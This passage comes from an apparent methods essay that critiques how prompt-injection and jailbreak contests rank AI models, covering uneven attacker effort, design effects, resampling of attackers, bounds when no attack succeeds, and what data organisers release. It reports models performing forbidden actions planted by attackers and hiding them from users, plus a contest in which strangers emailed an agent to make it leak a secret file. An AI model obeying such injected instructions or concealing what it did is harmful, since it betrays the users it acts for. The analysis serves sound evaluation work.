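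According to the leaderboard, attackers had claimed every $300 bounty for a first break that Gray Swan paid on the other 21 models by the end of March. Three people won the four bounties on o3, one for each week's behaviours, between April 4 and April 6. All three finished in the top 60 of almost 2,000 participants. Strong attackers therefore had a reason to concentrate on o3 just when they had little left to gain from attacking the other models.

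These attackers also had four weeks of practice. In the first week, nobody had broken all of the new behaviours on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until almost four days had passed. In each of the next three weeks, it took about a day. The later behaviours may have been easier, but the attackers had probably also learned a good deal, all of which they could use on o3 from the start.

If late entry inflated o3's ASR by a third, o3 belonged in third place rather than sixth. For it to belong in first, the inflation would have to be more than two thirds. In the transfer tests, attacks that had worked on o3 were among the most successful against other models. Attacks on robust models usually transfer well, so this result is consistent with o3 being more robust than sixth place suggests. But attackers who already had a collection of widely effective attacks would produce the same pattern on any late entrant.

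Gray Swan could largely settle this by comparing o3 with the other models on attempts from the same people in the same four days. That would equalise practice, but not the incentives from the bounties. The public totals don't separate attempts by date, and they kept changing after the contest because the platform stayed open. Between May and October 2025, o3 gained 766 attempts and 12 breaks.

### The Arena's defence of its order

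The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published in March 2026, had 464 attackers and 13 models, with attack success rates (ASRs) from 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven and that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, but they argue that the ranking reflects differences between the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and ASR showed no clear relationship with the number of attackers. Breaks grew almost linearly with attempts, and the order of the models stayed largely stable as they did.

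The head counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so most of the 130 to 160 people counted contributed little. Suppose two equally robust models each have 145 attackers, and a small core makes 88% of the attempts on each. The core on one model succeeds 6% of the time, the core on the other is weaker and succeeds 3% of the time, and everyone else succeeds 1% of the time. The ASRs are then 5.4% and 2.8%, which makes one model look about twice as robust as the other.

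The lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that head counts had no effect. With only 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the head counts vary so little that any effect would be hard to detect.

Straight break curves show that the factors behind a model's ASR stayed roughly constant. In the earlier example, experts made 90% of the attempts on model A and 10% of those on model B. If those shares held throughout, both curves would be straight and the models' order would stay the same, even though it was wrong.

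The shuffled names and random starting models deserve more weight, because they kept experts from seeking out Claude for its reputation. Attackers could still choose which models to continue with after seeing some replies. If beginners abandoned hard models while experts stayed, the robust models faced better attackers, and the true gaps are larger than the published ones. Reused attacks have the opposite effect, widening the published gaps, because they add breaks mainly on models that somebody has already broken.

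The gap between the models at the two ends of the ranking is too large for any of this to explain easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 17 times Claude Opus 4.5's, and the two models were also far apart in the replay.

Part of the seventeenfold gap comes from the rule that a model must also hide the attack from the user. Gemini carried out the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts and passed both judges in about 53% of those cases, which gives its ASR of 8.5%. Opus passed both in only 24% of such cases, so its ASR of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Judged on harmful actions alone, Gemini would be about eight times as vulnerable as Opus. These figures are approximate because nine of the Arena's 41 scenarios used only one judge.

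The same adjustment brings the Claude models much closer together. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR was 1.3%, more than two and a half times that of Opus, but its estimated rate of harmful actions is about 3% of attempts, only one and a half times that of Opus. On this evidence, someone who would notice and undo a harmful action has little reason to prefer Opus, but someone who relies entirely on the model's final message has good reason to.

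### What 12,000 attempts are worth

The usual confidence interval treats each attempt as separate evidence. But someone who has failed on a model fifty times will probably fail again, so the fifty-first failure says less about the model than a first failure by somebody new. Statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

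design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per person, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two attempts by the same person on the same model. If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full, and if ρ is 1, a person's attempts after the first add no information.

Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts. If 150 people made 80 each and ρ was 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95, so the attempts carry as much information as about 2,400 independent ones. More attempts by the same people could never raise that number above 150 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000.

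The value of 0.05 is an assumption, because neither contest has published ρ. It can be translated into differences between people:

ρ = variance of attackers' success rates ÷ [ASR × (1 − ASR)]

At an ASR of 2.5%, a ρ of 0.05 means attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. That seems plausible for a crowd in which most people rarely succeed and a few succeed regularly.

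Equal effort is the less realistic assumption. When people make different numbers of attempts, m should be an average that gives more weight to active people, Σmᵢ² ÷ Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of attempts by person i. If activity on Opus was as concentrated as in the Arena overall, about 16 of the 150 people made 88% of the attempts. If attempts were also split equally within each group, m would rise from 80 to about 580.

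| Assumption about Opus 4.5's attackers | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% interval for its ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts independent | 12,000 | 0.4%–0.6% |
| Equal effort, ρ = 0.05 | 2,400 | 0.3%–0.9% |
| Concentrated effort, ρ = 0.01 | 1,800 | 0.3%–1.0% |
| Concentrated effort, ρ = 0.05 | 400 | 0.1%–1.8% |

The last interval includes the ASRs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5. It is far below Gemini's interval, which would be about 6% to 12% under the same assumptions. This kind of error therefore can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking, but it might explain the order of the three Claude models.

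### Intervals for ranks

An organiser with the full log can resample attackers instead of guessing ρ. For the Arena, a program draws 464 people at random with replacement from the 464 participants, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of each drawn person's attempts on every model, then recalculates every ASR and ranks the models. The program repeats the draw and ranking several thousand times. A model's rank interval is the range of places it takes in the middle 95% of the repetitions, such as third to seventh.

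Resampling attackers rather than attempts shows when a model's rank depends on one attacker. Each attacker is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If a model ranks poorly because a single attacker found one good template and used it dozens of times, its rank will improve in the resamples that omit that attacker.

It also accounts for the same people having attacked several models. If most people who tried both Opus and Sonnet did worse against Opus, the order of the two could be quite certain even though their separate intervals overlap. This is an advantage over the design effect formula, which is applied to one model at a time.

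Where attackers shared a technique, it's better to resample them as a group. If the ranking is supposed to apply to behaviours outside the contest, the program should resample behaviours too. Resampling doesn't remove bias, because if experts concentrated on one model, they will also be concentrated on it in nearly every draw.

Without the log, a reader can still ask how large a design effect would have to be before a gap stopped being statistically significant. These are the results for the 2025 challenge, treating the errors on different models as independent:

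| Models compared | Gap in ASR | Design effect that would erase the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking | 0.16 points | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.24 points | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.5 and Spica | 0.41 points | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.57 points | 20 |
| First and last place | 5.03 points | 720 |

Even if the nearly 2,000 participants had divided the attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet equally, each would have made about 60 on each version. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect would be about 4, which is enough to make the gap between first and second place statistically insignificant. The top attackers were much more active than average, so the true design effect was probably higher. Comparing each person's results on both versions might make the gap significant again, but only Gray Swan and those it has shared the data with can do that.

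Such comparisons also give a rough rank interval. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models that are clearly more robust, and its worst is the total minus the number that are clearly less robust. If attempts were independent, o3 would be between fourth and eighth. With a design effect of 8 for every model, it would be between third and ninth. These intervals are slightly too narrow, because 22 models make 231 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 12 false differences even if all the models were equally robust.

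A leaderboard could show the rank "4–8" for all five models in the middle group. Giving o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku separate ranks suggests a difference that the data can't support, since both have an ASR of 2.45%.

### When nobody succeeds

Some recent tests have recorded no breaks at all. This doesn't mean that the chance of a break is zero. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

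p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's test of browser agents running on Opus 5. Attackers might still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios (an upper bound of 3 ÷ 129).

The bound also applies to behaviours that attackers never broke. On Opus 4.5, these were 24 of the Arena's 37 behaviours. If attackers spread their attempts evenly, each behaviour received about 324, which rules out only success rates above 0.9%. That limit is higher than the model's overall ASR, so an unbroken behaviour may be no safer than the average one.

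In early 2026, a small public contest invited strangers to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in three days and none succeeded. Willison (2026) gives later totals of 6,000 attempts by 2,000 people, still without a leak.

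Taken at face value, 6,000 failures put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt. Repeat attempts by the same person hardly change this estimate, since people averaged three each. But the assistant kept a memory across emails, and after a few hundred attacks it began to skip messages that looked similar to earlier ones. It also noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Some of the 6,000 attempts therefore barely tested it, and a lone attacker would have faced an assistant that earlier attacks had not alerted.

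The result also depends on who took part. Irrarázaval says that most attacks were single messages and that a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails would be more dangerous. Willison similarly warns that the failed attacks don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Counting people instead of attempts gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 2,000, so as many as one person in 670 might be able to succeed. If one person in 2,000 could, there would be a 37% chance that no such person took part.

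Attack logs also can't rank two models if neither was broken. If 1,000 attempts on one model and 10,000 on another all fail, the upper bounds on their break rates are 0.3% and 0.03%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the number of attempts.

### Breaks that don't repeat

When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. The original breaks could still have been real, because a model's responses vary and the researchers selected these attacks because they had worked once. Suppose 100 attacks each have a 50% chance of working. About 50 will succeed the first time, and about 25 of those will succeed when rerun, even though neither the attacks nor the model has changed.

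Good attacks can also fail by chance. Opus 4.5's ASR corresponds to about 60 breaks. If each of those attacks had a 50% chance of succeeding, the log probably contains about 60 equally good attacks that failed. Lucky successes and unlucky failures cancel out on average, so running each attack only once doesn't bias the ASR. But it does make the list of broken behaviours unreliable, because a single response can determine whether a behaviour is on it.

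Dziemian and colleagues suggest running each attack several times and resampling the results. This would reduce the error from variable responses, but not the error that comes from having a particular set of 464 attackers. An organiser who ran every attack a hundred times and resampled only the responses would get very narrow intervals, but they would not show how much the rankings might change with different attackers.

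### What later results have published

Newer publications have not made contest rankings much easier to check. Gray Swan planned to update the Arena quarterly, according to Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Reflection's report on its Beam model lists rounds up to August 2026, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* has no comparable analysis of them. Gray Swan's announcement of the $300,000 challenge on October 20, 2026 included no results.

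System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain more recent figures. In September 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the benchmark built from the Arena. Anthropic's cards also give success rates for repeated attempts, which contests rarely publish. Other developers may disclose less. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreak success against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over multi-turn conversations, and that OpenAI's card had no equivalent figures. But a benchmark with fixed attacks can't show how attackers in a contest divided their effort, so readers can't use even a detailed card to check whether the contest's ranking was right.

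The organisers have shared much more data privately than publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the Arena's full dataset, and developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The public gets the evaluation software and 95 attacks on a Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. For the 2025 challenge, sponsoring labs received the full set of attacks. Seven of the 22 models in that ranking remained anonymous at their developers' request, so outsiders can't retest them.

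| Needed to check the ranking | 2025 challenge | Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and attempts per model | Published | Published |
| Attempts per attacker on each model | Not published | Only attacker counts and overall concentration |
| Dates when each model was available | Only that two joined late | Published by wave |
| Judge's error rate on each model | A few examples of errors | Not published |
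| Which attacks reuse earlier ones | Summary of the main families | Summary of the main families |

### The minimum release

To let others check a ranking, a contest should release one row per attempt, including failures and attempts that nobody submitted for judging. Each row needs the model, the behaviour, the time, the attempt number, each judge's verdict, a random code for the attacker and another code that links near-identical attacks. With these columns, an outsider could resample attackers, cut each sequence of attempts at its first break, compare o3 with its rivals over the same four days and see whether the same experts attacked every model.

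The rows can leave out the attacks, which removes the main security objection. Some organisers are willing to share more. Microsoft released a dataset from LLMail-Inject, and Irarrázaval links to a full attack log.

Some necessary facts concern the whole contest and would fit on a page: when each model and behaviour was available, any outages, how the software chose each person's first model, what earned money, and how the organiser removed duplicates. The organiser should also have people check a random sample of verdicts on each model, check extra recorded breaks, and publish the errors they find.

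Privacy is a more serious obstacle than security. Leaderboards name the most active attackers and show their exact number of breaks, so a reader could match those totals to the random codes. Gray Swan could ask participants for permission in the contest rules, or release a smaller table with only the number of attempts and the position of the first break for each combination of attacker, model and behaviour. Researchers could still use that table to compute survival curves and resample by attacker, but they couldn't see the order in which people moved between models.

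If even the smaller table is too sensitive to publish, the organiser can run the resampling and publish the code with a rank interval for each model. The AI Security Institute and CAISI already hold the data they would need to confirm the result for the Arena.
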